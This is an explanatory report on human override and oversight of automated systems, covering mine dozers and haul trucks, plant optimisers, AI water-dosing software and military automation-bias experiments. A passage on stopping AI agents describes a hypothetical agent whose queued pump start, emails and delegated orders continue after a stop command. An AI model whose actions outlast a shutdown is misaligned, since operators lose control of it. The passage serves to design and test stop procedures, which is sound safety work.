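*Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (NSW Resources Regulator, 2019) describes an accident at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales on 27 May 2019. Three bulldozers were pushing material along parallel strips called slots. An operator at a remote station made the first push in each slot by remote control. The dozer then repeated the push on its own for up to 12 passes before the operator had to reconnect.

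That afternoon a trainee, working under instruction, was supervising all three. An excavator was clearing loose rock behind the slots, and a rule barred manned machines from any slot in use. At about 1.40 pm the excavator moved past the end of an earth bank into slot 16 while a dozer was reversing towards it. The trainee was looking for a fault on another dozer, whose camera views filled the main screen. The dozer in slot 16 appeared only in small pictures at the side.

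The dozer hit the excavator and pushed it about 1.5 metres into the base of the rock face. It kept reversing towards its programmed position and hit the excavator several more times. The dozer lost traction, and about 14 seconds after the first contact its control system registered a fault and it stopped. The excavator operator was unhurt.

The remote station had controls for taking over a dozer, but this override failed because the person who could use it was attending to another machine. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues consider this entirely understandable, since people are poor at keeping watch for long periods and the display did little to draw attention to the danger. The excavator operator had every reason to notice the dozer by the time it struck.

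The mine then fitted excavators with a cab control that stops every semi-autonomous dozer, and required anyone entering the area on foot to carry a stop device, Mining Monthly reported. It also installed a proximity system that sounds an alarm when a dozer comes close to an excavator and stops the dozer if it comes closer still. With the cab control alone, an operator who reacted three seconds after the first contact could have prevented most of the pushing that followed. Preventing the first contact would have required the operator to see the dozer coming, or the proximity system to stop it.

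### Returning a truck to service

A heavy truck that has been stopped on a haul road might move again. *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), from DMIRS, the state mining regulator at the time, describes how this hazard nearly injured two people in Western Australia in December 2019.

When a trailer that provided wireless coverage failed, several vehicles lost their connection and two driverless trucks stopped. Staff assumed the trucks had also lost their connection and could not resume work by themselves, so two operators went to drive them away manually. Both trucks were in fact still connected, and had stopped in exception mode because the system was holding a safety boundary around nearby vehicles that had lost contact.

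Staff meanwhile deactivated those vehicles in the system. Deactivating the last one removed its boundary, which had kept the trucks stopped. Both trucks resumed their last command, sounded two blasts of the horn and drove forward while the operators were trying to board. One operator got into the cab and took control, while the other moved out of the way.

The cab had a working override, and one person reached it in time. Another override had created the danger by letting staff deactivate vehicles whose safety boundaries were keeping the trucks stopped. DMIRS listed this ability to override critical safety controls as a contributory cause, along with limited network backup and confusion about what the trucks do in each mode. The operators had also missed the trucks' status lights. A truck in exception mode pauses until the obstacle clears, but people may approach a truck only when it is in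 suspended mode.

DMIRS called on mines to define the states in which people may approach a truck and to make those states recognisable in the field. It also called on mines to assess the risks before letting staff manually override safety controls, and to consider moving stranded trucks by remote control so that nobody has to walk up to them.

Driving a recovered truck away also has risks. In October 2018, a worker boarded a truck that had stopped on a ramp and drove it into the path of a passing truck. The restarted truck had not yet begun to broadcast its position, and nothing in the cab warned the driver of the delay. Every component had worked as intended, so Burgess-Limerick and colleagues argue that mines cannot rely only on risk analyses that look for broken parts.

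These cases and the code of practice suggest an order for returning a truck to service. The controller suspends the truck, and the person on the ground checks its mode light before approaching. Someone then clears the fault or drives the truck away, after confirming that other vehicles can detect it. Once everyone has left the area and acknowledged the change, the controller restores autonomous mode. The code warns against restarting a truck remotely without a proper view of its surroundings, and recommends calibration and testing when a machine returns to autonomous service.

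### Optimisers in processing plants

People have more time to intervene in a processing plant. In a typical copper plant, a large rotating mill grinds the ore with water. The slurry passes into flotation tanks, where chemicals called reagents help the copper minerals stick to air bubbles and rise to the surface. An optimiser is software that looks for the combination of feed rate, water flow and reagent dose that recovers the most metal or processes the most ore within the plant's limits.

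Plants run optimisers in either advisory or closed-loop mode. In closed-loop mode, the operator can still narrow the range of a setpoint, remove one variable from the optimiser's control, or switch off the whole optimiser.

In a hypothetical case, an optimiser has been raising the feed rate because the ore has been soft all morning. Harder ore then arrives, and the mill begins to fill faster than it can grind. The operator hears the mill's sound change and cuts the feed from 2,000 to 1,700 tonnes an hour. The optimiser may raise the feed again at its next calculation if its data still indicate soft ore, so she switches it off.

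She also has reason to be cautious because a blocked mill may stop production for hours, and she may have to explain it to her manager. Nobody is likely to notice that the plant could have processed 2 per cent more ore that afternoon. An operator who is held responsible for blockages but gets no credit for extra ore will sensibly switch the optimiser off early and turn it back on late. Operators may also switch it off because their own manual changes have made it perform badly, which The Chemical Engineer reported happening at refineries and chemical plants.

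Plants can measure this behaviour in two ways, but both can mislead. Utilisation is the share of operating time for which the optimiser is on. An optimiser that runs for 22 hours out of 24 has a utilisation of 92 per cent, but it may have done very little if operators had narrowed its limits until every setpoint was stuck at one end of its range. The acceptance rate is the share of recommendations that staff apply. Staff who accept five recommendations out of six have a high acceptance rate, even if the five were tiny adjustments and the sixth was the only one that mattered.

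### AIDA at Batu Hijau

PT Amman Mineral Nusa Tenggara (AMMAN), which runs the Batu Hijau copper and gold mine on the Indonesian island of Sumbawa, has developed an advisory system called Artificial Intelligence Dashboard Automation (AIDA). The Indonesian news site Okezone describes the system in an article that relies on AMMAN's account. AIDA combines historical and live plant data, and its Set Point Optimizer recommends values for variables such as reagent dose and water flow. Operations staff and metallurgists review the recommendations every four hours, before anyone applies them.

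The team reviews the recommendations every four hours, which gives it time to compare them with laboratory results and with what it knows about the ore. Nearly 100,000 tonnes of ore a day move towards the plant's grinding mill, so the plant may take in more than 16,000 tonnes between reviews. According to the article, operating conditions can also change within minutes and affect the result. A review can keep a bad recommendation out of the plant, but operators would have to correct any setting that becomes wrong before the next review.

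AMMAN says process improvements and AI together raised mineral recovery by about 2.5 per cent. The figure does not separate the effects of AIDA, the human review and the other improvements. To measure the review's effect, AMMAN would need to record which recommendations the team rejected and estimate what would have happened if it had accepted them. The article gives no acceptance rate. AIDA is a useful example of how a mine can arrange human approval, but the article is weak evidence that the approval improves decisions.

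### Rating a control room's authority

Mine controllers can have a stop button and still be unsure when to press it. Chirgwin (2026), in *Human Authority in the Age of Intelligent Systems*, proposes a Human Authority Index to assess this problem by rating three properties of a workplace. Decision clarity covers whether people know what they may decide, can understand what the system is doing and know when to override it. Cognitive sustainability covers whether they can cope with the workload and keep their skills over time. Psychosocial safety covers whether they feel they have real influence and can raise concerns without fear of blame.

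Chirgwin illustrates the index with two versions of a remote operations centre for driverless trucks. In the low-authority version, each operator manages more than 20 trucks as well as other equipment. Trucks stop or change route without explanation, and operators don't know whether to step in or wait for the system to resolve the problem. Frequent false alarms make them less attentive, they rarely practise manual control, and they worry that managers will scrutinise any intervention.

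In the high-authority version, the screen shows why a truck has acted, what the system recommends, and whether the operator may observe, intervene or escalate. The centre has reduced 11 alarm categories to four priority levels. Operators practise overrides in simulations, and managers have told them they will not be blamed for interventions made in good faith. Near-miss reports rise by 34 per cent.

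The 34 per cent rise is hypothetical. Chirgwin built the scenario from published patterns of behaviour in the industry and states that it cannot confirm the index. Even a real rise of this size would be ambiguous, because staff might be having more near misses or reporting them more openly. The low-authority version of the scenario does resemble real control rooms in some respects. In earlier fieldwork quoted by Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, Chirgwin saw controllers go up to six hours without a break, often because nobody could replace them.

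An appendix turns the index into a score out of 100. It adds a fourth property, work design, and gives each property 25 points. The points are divided among 14 questions. The question on override capability is worth 8 points and covers whether a person can meaningfully override the system and whether the mine has documented and tested how to do so. Keeping operators' practical skills current is worth 10 points, as is explicitly assigning to people the decisions that need human judgement.

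Because the points are added up, a control room with no working override could lose all 8 points and still score 92. Chirgwin allows users to adjust the weights, but a mine would do better to treat a tested stop as a minimum requirement and use the rest of the score to compare control rooms that meet it. Chirgwin leaves testing the scores against safety outcomes to future research, so nobody yet knows how much safer a control room with 80 points is than one with 60.

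## How are overrides used in water treatment?

Water treatment operators usually have longer to override a decision than mine controllers do, but they wait longer to find out whether they were right. *GVFs in the Real World* (Janjua, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes a drinking-water plant in Alberta, Canada, where staff typically change the chemical dose no more than once a day. A new dose changes the water pressure on the filter within 30 minutes, but overdosing can take months to show its full effect, as the filter gradually becomes less efficient.

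The table lists five decisions that plants commonly automate. The times for coagulant come from the Alberta plant. The other delays are typical values and vary from plant to plant.

| Decision | How soon it has an effect | What an operator can check independently |
|---|---|---|
| Coagulant dose | Filter pressure within 30 minutes; filter efficiency over months | A jar test, or the turbidity of a sample taken by hand |
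| Disinfectant dose | Chlorine level near the injection point within minutes; at distant taps after hours or days | A hand-held chlorine test in minutes; a bacterial culture in about a day |
| Aeration (blowing air into wastewater so that microbes can break down the waste) | Oxygen level within minutes; the microbe population over days or weeks | A portable oxygen meter, or a laboratory test for ammonia |
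| Pumping | Flow and pressure within seconds; tank levels over hours | A mechanical pressure gauge, or a look into the tank |
| Filter backwash (pumping water backwards through a filter to clean it) | Within minutes | Filter pressure before and after, or the colour of the waste water |

A check on a meter is independent only if the fault that might affect the meter cannot also affect the check. Two online meters fed by the same dirty pipe can agree and both be wrong. An operator can avoid both the pipe and the meters by testing a sample from the tank on a laboratory instrument. Some checks take too long to guide an override. For example, a bacterial culture shows whether yesterday's disinfection worked, so an operator who doubts today's chlorine dose has to decide from the chlorine level.

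Operators also know things that no sensor at the plant measures. Janjua and colleagues give the examples of a fire in the town, which suddenly increases demand on the pumps, and a change in farming upstream, which can alter the river's chemistry.

### One dosing decision from start to finish

Suppose the river plant is treating 1,200 cubic metres of water an hour with 30 milligrams of coagulant per litre, and the dosing model needs the operator's approval to change the dose by more than 5 milligrams per litre.

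At nine in the morning, the turbidity meter after the settling tank reads 4 units instead of the usual 1. The model treats this as a sign of too little coagulant and calculates a dose of 46. The plant's upper limit is 40, so the software cuts the recommendation to 40. This is still 10 more than the current dose, so the software displays the recommendation and holds it until the operator responds.

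The operator rejects the recommendation to raise the dose by a third because the river is clear, it has not rained for a week, and she can see nothing that would explain the increase. But she also trusts the settling-tank meter, so she switches the pump to manual control and enters 34 as a compromise.

Water takes two hours to pass through the settling tank. At eleven the meter still reads 4. Instead of raising the dose again, she takes a sample at the tank outlet and measures it in the laboratory, which gives a reading of 1. Dirt on the online meter's lens has been causing a false reading, and the water never needed a dose above 30.

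The operator's dose wasted 4 grams per cubic metre, or 9.6 kilograms over the two hours. The model's dose would have wasted 24 kilograms. If the plant's override log compared only these two doses, the override would count as a success because the operator's dose did less harm. But both doses were wrong for the same reason, and someone reading the log can see this only if it includes the laboratory result.

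A colleague cleans the lens, and the reading falls back to 1. The operator returns the dose to 30, keeps the model in advisory mode until it recommends about 30 again, and then makes a bumpless transfer back to closed-loop mode. The model may take a while to recover if, like the prediction software that Janjua and colleagues built, it uses running averages of past readings as well as the latest ones. The false readings would then affect its recommendations until newer readings outweigh them.

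A five-minute test at nine o'clock would have prevented two hours of overdosing. The operator had good reason to doubt the recommendation, but she suspected the model rather than the meter. Meter faults like this are common. At the Alberta plant, dirt and moisture made sensors noisy and unreliable, and operators had to clean them by hand. Fouling there takes weeks to show up in the data, so a reading can drift without the sudden jump that made this operator suspicious.

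### Predicting the plant at Drayton Valley

Janjua and colleagues studied the water treatment plant in Drayton Valley, a town of about 8,000 people. From the start, the University of Alberta group wanted reinforcement learning to control treatment there. CIFAR (2021), a Canadian research organisation, described software that would react to changes in the river, bad weather and failed pumps. It also reported that the team said the project was not about replacing people.

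The 2023 study was a first step towards that goal. Its software predicted sensor readings but did not adjust any equipment. The plant records 480 sensor values every second, and the group used the 185 that were not constant. In the main experiment, the software trained on four days of data from November 2022 and then predicted the readings for the fifth day. The group repeated the experiment with data from May, when the river is different, and got similar results.

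For each sensor, the software predicted a weighted sum of all future readings:

G = o₁ + γo₂ + γ²o₃ + …

Here o₁ is the next reading, o₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later readings less weight. With γ at 0.99 and one reading a second, a reading 100 seconds ahead counts about 37 per cent as much as the next one. The sum rises before the pressure on a filter does, so a good prediction of the sum gives early warning.

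The software does not have to wait 100 seconds to learn from a mistake. After each reading it calculates

error = new reading + (γ × new prediction) − old prediction

and corrects itself slightly. Suppose it predicted a sum of 5,000, the next reading is 52, and its new prediction is 5,010. The error is 52 + 4,959.9 − 5,000 = 11.9, so the old prediction was a little low.

On five sensors, these predictions had a lower normalised error than forecasts of the single reading 100 seconds ahead. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two methods predict different quantities. In a longer test that is more relevant to supervision, Janjua and colleagues trained the software on November data and tested it on the first week of December, once with learning switched off and once with it on. Both versions' predictions of water temperature and membrane pressure started far from the correct values,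 and only the version that kept learning closed the gap.

The software therefore probably has to keep learning as the river changes, but this makes the operator's job harder. An operator who knew in November when to doubt the software may find that it makes different mistakes in December.

The group ran all these tests by replaying recorded data in order. This is as good as a live test for software that only predicts, because its predictions don't affect the plant. It would not be enough for testing a controller or an override, because the records contain results only for the doses the plant used.

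Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, continued the work with data from a membrane-filtration pilot at the same plant. They wanted to choose the software's learning rate, which sets how strongly new data changes it, without experimenting on a working plant, so they built simulators from the plant's records and tested different learning rates on them. Simulators that reused the most similar recorded situations produced realistic membrane pressures over 30,000 steps, whereas neural networks tended to break down after 50 to 100. The better simulators also generally ranked the learning rates correctly on a week of data, but they reproduced specific later periods, such as a given month, poorly.

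The software in this study still took no actions. The stand-ins did not represent actions either, so an operator could not use them to see what would have happened if she had chosen another dose.

*Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026) presents a simulator of one wastewater plant that operators can use to screen options. It includes operator review as an explicit step because the model learned from ordinary operation, so its answers may not reflect cause and effect. For example, if operators have always turned up the air when ammonia was high, a model trained on their records could associate more air with more ammonia. An operator who knows why the air was turned up can reject advice based on that association.

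### From prediction to control

A commercial system goes further than the published research. Martha White, a co-author of both Alberta studies, co-founded RLCore, whose software controls equipment at Drayton Valley. Hemmadi (2025), in *The very boring ways AI is actually changing the world*, reports that the software continually adjusts the amount of chemicals and how often the plant washes its filters. Operators set the ranges for these adjustments, and the software runs on servers at the plant, so it does not depend on an outside connection.

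Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley’s Water Operations* reports that the pilot cut chemical use by 13 per cent and the water wasted during backwashing by 15 per cent. RLCore's *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent* reports a 13 per cent cut in chemical costs, rather than use, and says the plant's average response time fell from 12 hours to one. The company calls the change in response time a 95 per cent improvement, but it is about 92 per cent.

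These results are encouraging, but neither account explains how anyone separated the software's effect from changes in the river. In winter the Drayton Valley plant draws clean water from under the ice, while the spring thaw brings mud and organic matter. Comparing a muddy spring without the software to a clear winter with it could show a large saving even if the software had no effect. Alternating daily between the software and operators, as Luo and colleagues did between two controllers in their cooling trials, would remove much of this problem, but it would not capture effects on the filters that last longer than a day.

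RLCore has also worked at Edmonton's wastewater plant, where, according to Alberta Enterprise (2025), its software reduces odours and helps cut chemical costs. In June 2026 the company launched RLTune and claimed improvements of 15 to 25 per cent in chemical and energy consumption from live deployments. It says operators can extend the software's autonomy in stages and keep "explicit override authority at all times".

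None of the accounts of Drayton Valley or RLTune states how often operators intervened, and readers cannot infer it from the published savings. Researchers have measured operators' interventions in a simulated pasteurisation plant, but a working utility would need to count them from its own override log.

Using software to control dosing can greatly increase the number of decisions open to override. In WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*, White points out that people do not have time to change a dosing rate every five minutes. Software that did so would make 288 decisions a day at a plant where staff had made about one. Operators could not review them all, so they would exercise most of their control by setting ranges beforehand.

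Operators may still need to step in when they have information that the software lacks. Ganesh Rao, RLCore's chief executive, gives the example of a big football game that will raise the load on the system. White says the software does not learn directly from operators' overrides, although the historical data used to prepare it reflects their past choices. An operator who overrides it for one game may therefore have to do so again for the next. But the software will also not learn directly from a mistaken override, such as the dose of 34 in the example above.

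### The Oldsmar case

The best-known override in water treatment took place in Oldsmar, Florida, and did not involve AI. Oldsmar, a city of nearly 15,000 people near Tampa, treats salty groundwater at a plant that can produce 2 million gallons a day (American Society of Civil Engineers, 2021). The plant adds sodium hydroxide, or lye, to control acidity and remove metals (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2021). Large amounts of lye cause burns, vomiting and bleeding.

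On 5 February 2021, according to CyberScoop, an employee reportedly saw someone log in to the plant's system remotely at about 8 am but was not concerned, because colleagues often did so. At about 1.30 pm the sodium hydroxide setpoint rose, from about 100 parts per million to 11,100 according to Route Fifty's *Florida city water cyber incident allegedly caused by employee error* (2023). The sheriff said, as reported by Good Morning America, that an intruder was in the system for three to five minutes and that the operator restored the setting to 100 as soon as the intruder left.

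Al Braithwaite, Oldsmar's former city manager, later disputed that there had been an intruder and called the episode a "non-event" caused by user error. Industrial Cyber's *Oldsmar water treatment plant incident allegedly caused by human error* reports his account that an employee clicked the wrong buttons and told his supervisors, and that staff resolved the problem in two minutes. The FBI investigated for four months, but the article gives only Braithwaite's account of the outcome.

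If an intruder changed the setpoint, the case shows an operator noticing a dangerous command that he had not given and reversing it within minutes. If the employee changed it by accident, he corrected his own mistake, which is easier because he was already looking at the right screen. The case would then be weak evidence that operators notice errors made by other people or by machines.

The screen accepted a value 111 times the normal one, whoever entered it. A setpoint limit of, say, 200 parts per million would have rejected it. NCC Group's *Florida city's water supply attack* (2021) reports that officials said at the time that other safeguards would have raised alarms if the operator had missed the change.

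The equipment may also have limited the dose. At full capacity, the plant treats about 5.3 cubic metres of water a minute. Dosing that flow at 100 parts per million takes about half a kilogram of sodium hydroxide a minute, while 11,100 parts per million would take 58 kilograms. A pump chosen for the normal dose probably could not deliver close to that much. Plants can deliberately fit dosing pumps that are too small to deliver a dangerous dose, which protects the water even if the operator and the software both fail.

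### Stopping tasks that an agent has queued

Reversing one setpoint was enough at Oldsmar. AI agents are harder to stop because they can schedule actions for later or pass them to other programs. *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task*, Gleb Tsipursky's November 2026 guest column in Water Online, argues that a utility's stop command has to cover those actions too.

Suppose an automated agent at a water company predicts that a storage tank will run low overnight. It schedules a pump to start at 2 am, emails a contractor about a leaking valve, and instructs a second agent to order chemicals. At 11 pm an operator learns that the tank's level sensor is faulty and stops the first agent. If the stop command only closes that agent's session, the pump will still start at 2 am, and the second agent will still place the order.

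In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky proposes a drill for internet providers that a water utility could adapt. An employee gives a test agent several harmless, simulated changes, including some that wait in a queue, and withdraws its permission halfway through. Someone then checks independently that the queued actions stopped, that the agent's login credentials no longer work, that any tasks it had delegated were cancelled, and that the logs recorded all this. Tsipursky also recommends that credentials expire at a set time and that delegated tasks inherit the same limits. He argues for the drill but gives no results from any utility that has tried it.

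Water utilities would need to exempt some scheduled tasks from cancellation, because cancelling everything can be dangerous. Suppose an agent has opened a valve to drain a tank and scheduled it to close in 20 minutes. Cancelling the scheduled command would leave the valve open. The stop procedure should cancel tasks that start something new, but it should either complete tasks that return equipment to a safe state or hand those tasks to an operator or fallback controller. Engineers have to sort the tasks in advance, since an operator in a hurry cannot go through a long queue one item at a time.

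For now, the queued task is more likely to be an email or a purchase order than a chemical dose. AWWA's *DC Water adds agents to its roster* (2026) describes an agent at Washington's water utility that contacts people on a list and follows up with them. A January column in Water Online (2026) describes agents that could collect quotes for pipes and draft a purchase order, but adds that most deployments do not act autonomously. Utilities could therefore practise stopping agents while failing to stop one would have a minor consequence, such as an unwanted delivery.

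Tsipursky's water column begins with Charlotte Water, the utility serving Charlotte, North Carolina. The utility's director, Angela Charles, told the Water Environment Federation's 2026 conference that employees worry about AI while managers look for useful ways to apply it. The utility responded with an AI framework that involves employees. Tsipursky argues that the utility should next test whether its controls work in practice.

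Other utilities have involved staff in setting rules for AI. *From Data Chaos to AI Readiness* describes how DC Water's employees helped shape its plans over four months. The utility mapped more than 40 AI and data projects and wrote its first governance framework, which covers policies and accountability.

Employees could contribute knowledge to a stop procedure as well as consent to it. Operators know which valves must not stay half open, which orders a supplier will ship within the hour, and which colleague would be alone on a night shift when an agent misbehaves. Newton, in *Building The Augmented Operator*, argues that managers should prepare operators to supervise automation and question a model's outputs. A stop drill would let operators practice both, and let managers check whether the person on duty at 2 am has the authority and the login to stop the agent.

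## What do military simulations show about accepting and rejecting machine advice?

Researchers running a military simulation know at once whether a participant was right to override the software, because they decide which aircraft are hostile, whereas a water treatment operator who overrides a dose may wait months to find out. The researchers make the software misidentify some aircraft and count how many participants accept the error. They can give hundreds of people the same wrong advice, and nobody is hurt if they follow it.

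Simulations leave out fear, real consequences and pressure from commanders. A participant loses nothing by labelling a friendly aircraft as hostile, while an officer at sea may believe the ship is about to be hit and have a captain waiting for an answer. These pressures might make officers rely on the software or stick to a first impression, so the results can't be applied directly to real operations. Planted errors also distort behaviour. If half the advice is wrong, participants meet far more errors than users of a working system would, and some may become more suspicious.

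### Redirecting missiles in flight

Cummings (2006) argued in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that decision support systems are particularly vulnerable to ethical problems involving automation and accountability, and paid special attention to military uses. Some of the earlier simulation evidence comes from her work on the controls for the Tactical Tomahawk, a US Navy cruise missile that controllers can redirect after launch.

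Suppose an urgent target appears while four missiles are in the air. At level 3 of the automation scale described earlier, the software narrows the choice to the two missiles with enough fuel. At level 4 it names one. If that missile is already on its way to a more important target and the software has not allowed for this, a controller who is comparing two missiles may notice. A controller who sees only one name has less reason to compare anything. (The example is invented.)

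Cummings broke the retargeting task into steps to find where automation could help and where designers should avoid it. A test of a rough prototype of the decision aid revealed a potential for automation bias, and higher levels of automation did not necessarily improve controllers' performance. The test informed the design of one interface, so it does not establish how often naval crews would accept a bad recommendation. It is still a good reason not to assume that a system that suggests a single answer is better than one that lists several.

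In another of her simulations, one person supervised several drones. When the workload was light, operators' strategies changed little as the software gave more help. Operators did less well when the software made explicit recommendations and they could also ask other agencies to accept a later arrival at a target.

### Friend or enemy?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment, which used a much simpler task. Participants were 9,000 adults in nine countries, who were asked whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. The countries were the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

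Participants first learned to tell the aircraft apart by features such as the shape of the tail. They then did five untimed practice rounds and found out after each whether they were right. In the ten scored rounds that followed, they had 10 or 7 seconds for each picture, and part of the aircraft was hidden.

In eight out of nine rounds, the participant then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst. For example, someone who had answered "enemy" might read that an AI algorithm had identified the aircraft as friendly. The text described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing, and the advice was right or wrong at random. The screen repeated the participant's first answer and asked for a final one. In the remaining rounds, the participant received no advice and could not change her answer.

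Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most, because they would know enough to feel confident but not enough to see its limits. The results fit this pattern. When the advice came from an AI, people with the least AI background had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. People also changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, and less often if they had done well when practising.

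This curve measures reliance on the advice rather than error, because Horowitz and Kahn counted every change of answer, including changes from a wrong answer to a right one. A person who switched in a quarter of the rounds might have been gullible or might have used the advice well. Following the advice could also be reasonable for someone who found the pictures baffling, as many people evidently did. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing.

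### The West Point cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with future army officers. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course at the US Military Academy at West Point. The 236 who completed the survey earned a small bonus towards their course mark. The researchers compared them with the 702 people in the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

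This time the researchers separated good switches from bad ones. They used only the easier rounds with AI advice, because participants could check the advice then by looking at the picture again. They sorted the responses into four groups.

| The AI's advice | Participant switched to match it | Participant did not switch |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Automation bias | Correct rejection |
| Right | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |

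The main results were as follows.

| Measure | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Rounds classed as automation bias | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rounds classed as algorithm aversion | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of switching to wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

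The last row comes from a regression that used only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice score, AI background and trust in AI. Its figures are about twice the automation bias percentages because roughly half the easier rounds had correct advice, and nobody could follow wrong advice in those. The 95 per cent confidence intervals run from 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and from 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public. On either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

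Cadets also changed their answers less often than the public did. The paper's summary tables give rates of 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public, but its text gives 6.5 and 11.6 per cent, and the paper does not reconcile the two sets. In both sets, the cadets' rate was roughly 60 per cent of the public's. According to the second set, cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing, but whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to them.

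Kahn and colleagues interpret the response to testing as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Giving more weight to a tested system would be sensible in a real command post. In this experiment, though, the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right. The best strategy was to ignore the advice, because advice that is right half the time is no help in choosing between two answers. Cadets came closer to doing so than the public did, but they had no way of knowing this, so the result may partly reflect a general reluctance to change their minds.

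The algorithm aversion figures are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were far more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice, but the table apparently includes rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, with an AI adviser in four rounds out of nine, which makes about 520 advised rounds, almost exactly the 516 in the table. If half the advice was right, cadets kept their first answer in about 229 of the 258 rounds with correct advice. In many of those rounds, they had presumably already identified the aircraft correctly.

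The 44 per cent is therefore not the share of good advice that cadets rejected. A better measure would count only the rounds in which the AI was right and the cadet's first answer was wrong. Cadets probably had fewer such rounds than the public, given their practice scores, so the two groups could have similar totals even if they treated good advice differently. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer.

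### Was it the training?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' lower rate of automation bias, but they say they cannot prove it. West Point teaches all cadets about military technology and AI. Of the 236 cadets surveyed, 33 answered both AI quiz questions correctly, compared with 25 of some 9,000 people in the nine-country survey. Cadets were more enthusiastic about AI's uses but more doubtful of its accuracy. Among the public, people who thought AI more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed led by 6.9 points.

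The regression gives little support to the idea that knowledge of AI protected people from bad advice. Neither AI background nor trust in AI predicted automation bias once the analysis controlled for group. The gap between the groups remained when the analysis accounted for these two factors, so something else about the cadets, or about the two surveys, may explain it.

Several other differences between the cadets and the public sample could explain the results. The cadets volunteered through their own course director and may have taken the task more seriously than members of an online panel. They were mostly men at an American academy, while the public sample was 57 per cent women and came from nine countries. The public survey took place in 2022, three years before the cadets', and chatbots became common in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft does not depend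 on knowledge of technology, and that the average person still knows little about AI. Randomly assigning cadets to AI training before the task would test directly whether training explains the difference.

The experiment also covered only errors of commission, not omission, because no participant had the chance to act when the software gave no advice. The cadets were students answering a 12-minute survey. Kahn and colleagues recommend similar experiments with sergeants and with officers later in their careers, whose habits may differ.

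### From the simulator to a real fighter jet

The US military has also moved a simulated task into real aircraft. In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began its Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE), which uses dogfights, or close-range air combat, to develop AI that pilots can trust. The AI is meant to fly the aircraft while the pilot manages the wider battle.

The programme began in computer simulation. In August 2020, eight teams entered AI pilots in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated contest, and the winner then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (Javorsek, 2022), a slide presentation by an Air Force colonel, gives the score as 5–0 and attributes the win to the AI's better aiming and decisions. A simulated crash can't hurt the pilot, so the human's survival instinct may have had less effect than it would in the air.

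In December 2022, AI software flew a modified two-seat F-16 called the X-62A over California. The opponents and weapons were simulated, and a safety pilot was on board to take over if anything went wrong. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but some differences from the simulator results. Those differences are one reason to keep a working override when software moves from a simulator to a real vehicle.

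In 2023 the AI flew against F-16s flown by human pilots. The teams started with defensive manoeuvres, then moved on to nose-to-nose engagements. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, writes that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots had an independent way to disengage the AI, but they never had to use it during the dogfights.

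If the two aircraft were closing at 1,200 miles an hour, they were just over a second apart. As with the driverless truck, an override would have to come earlier, when the safety pilot could see that the AI was flying towards a dangerous position but still had time to turn away.

The absence of disengagements is encouraging but limited evidence, because the team made only 21 test flights. If the AI had needed a pilot to take over on one flight in ten, there would still have been about an 11 per cent chance of completing all 21 without a takeover. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the testing, so the flights did not all test the same system. Kohler mentions no faults planted to see whether the safety pilots would catch them. According to Breaking Defense (2024), officials withheld the AI's win-loss record on national security grounds, so the public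 does not know how well it fought.

### Measuring a pilot's trust in flight

Javorsek wanted far more flying than this. Developers of driverless cars measure progress in miles per disengagement, the average distance a car covers before its human supervisor takes over. He proposed measuring hours per disengagement for combat aircraft. He cited an estimate that a driverless car would need to drive 275 million miles to show that it was as trustworthy as a human driver, but the Air Force had only one or two suitable test aircraft. He therefore proposed adding AI assistance to ordinary crewed aircraft, so that whole squadrons could build up experience while pilots supervised the AI.

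Hours per disengagement has the same weakness as an override rate, because it also rises if the pilot stops watching. Researchers at the University of Iowa, whose laboratory took part in ACE, therefore measured where pilots looked as well as what they did.

Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, put nine pilots through nine live-flight scenarios. An autonomous agent controlled each pilot's aircraft in a dogfight while the pilot monitored it and worked on a separate task as mission manager. The researchers recorded whether the pilot disengaged the agent, how often the pilot checked on it, and how hard the pilot was working, and compared these measures with conventional trust questionnaires.

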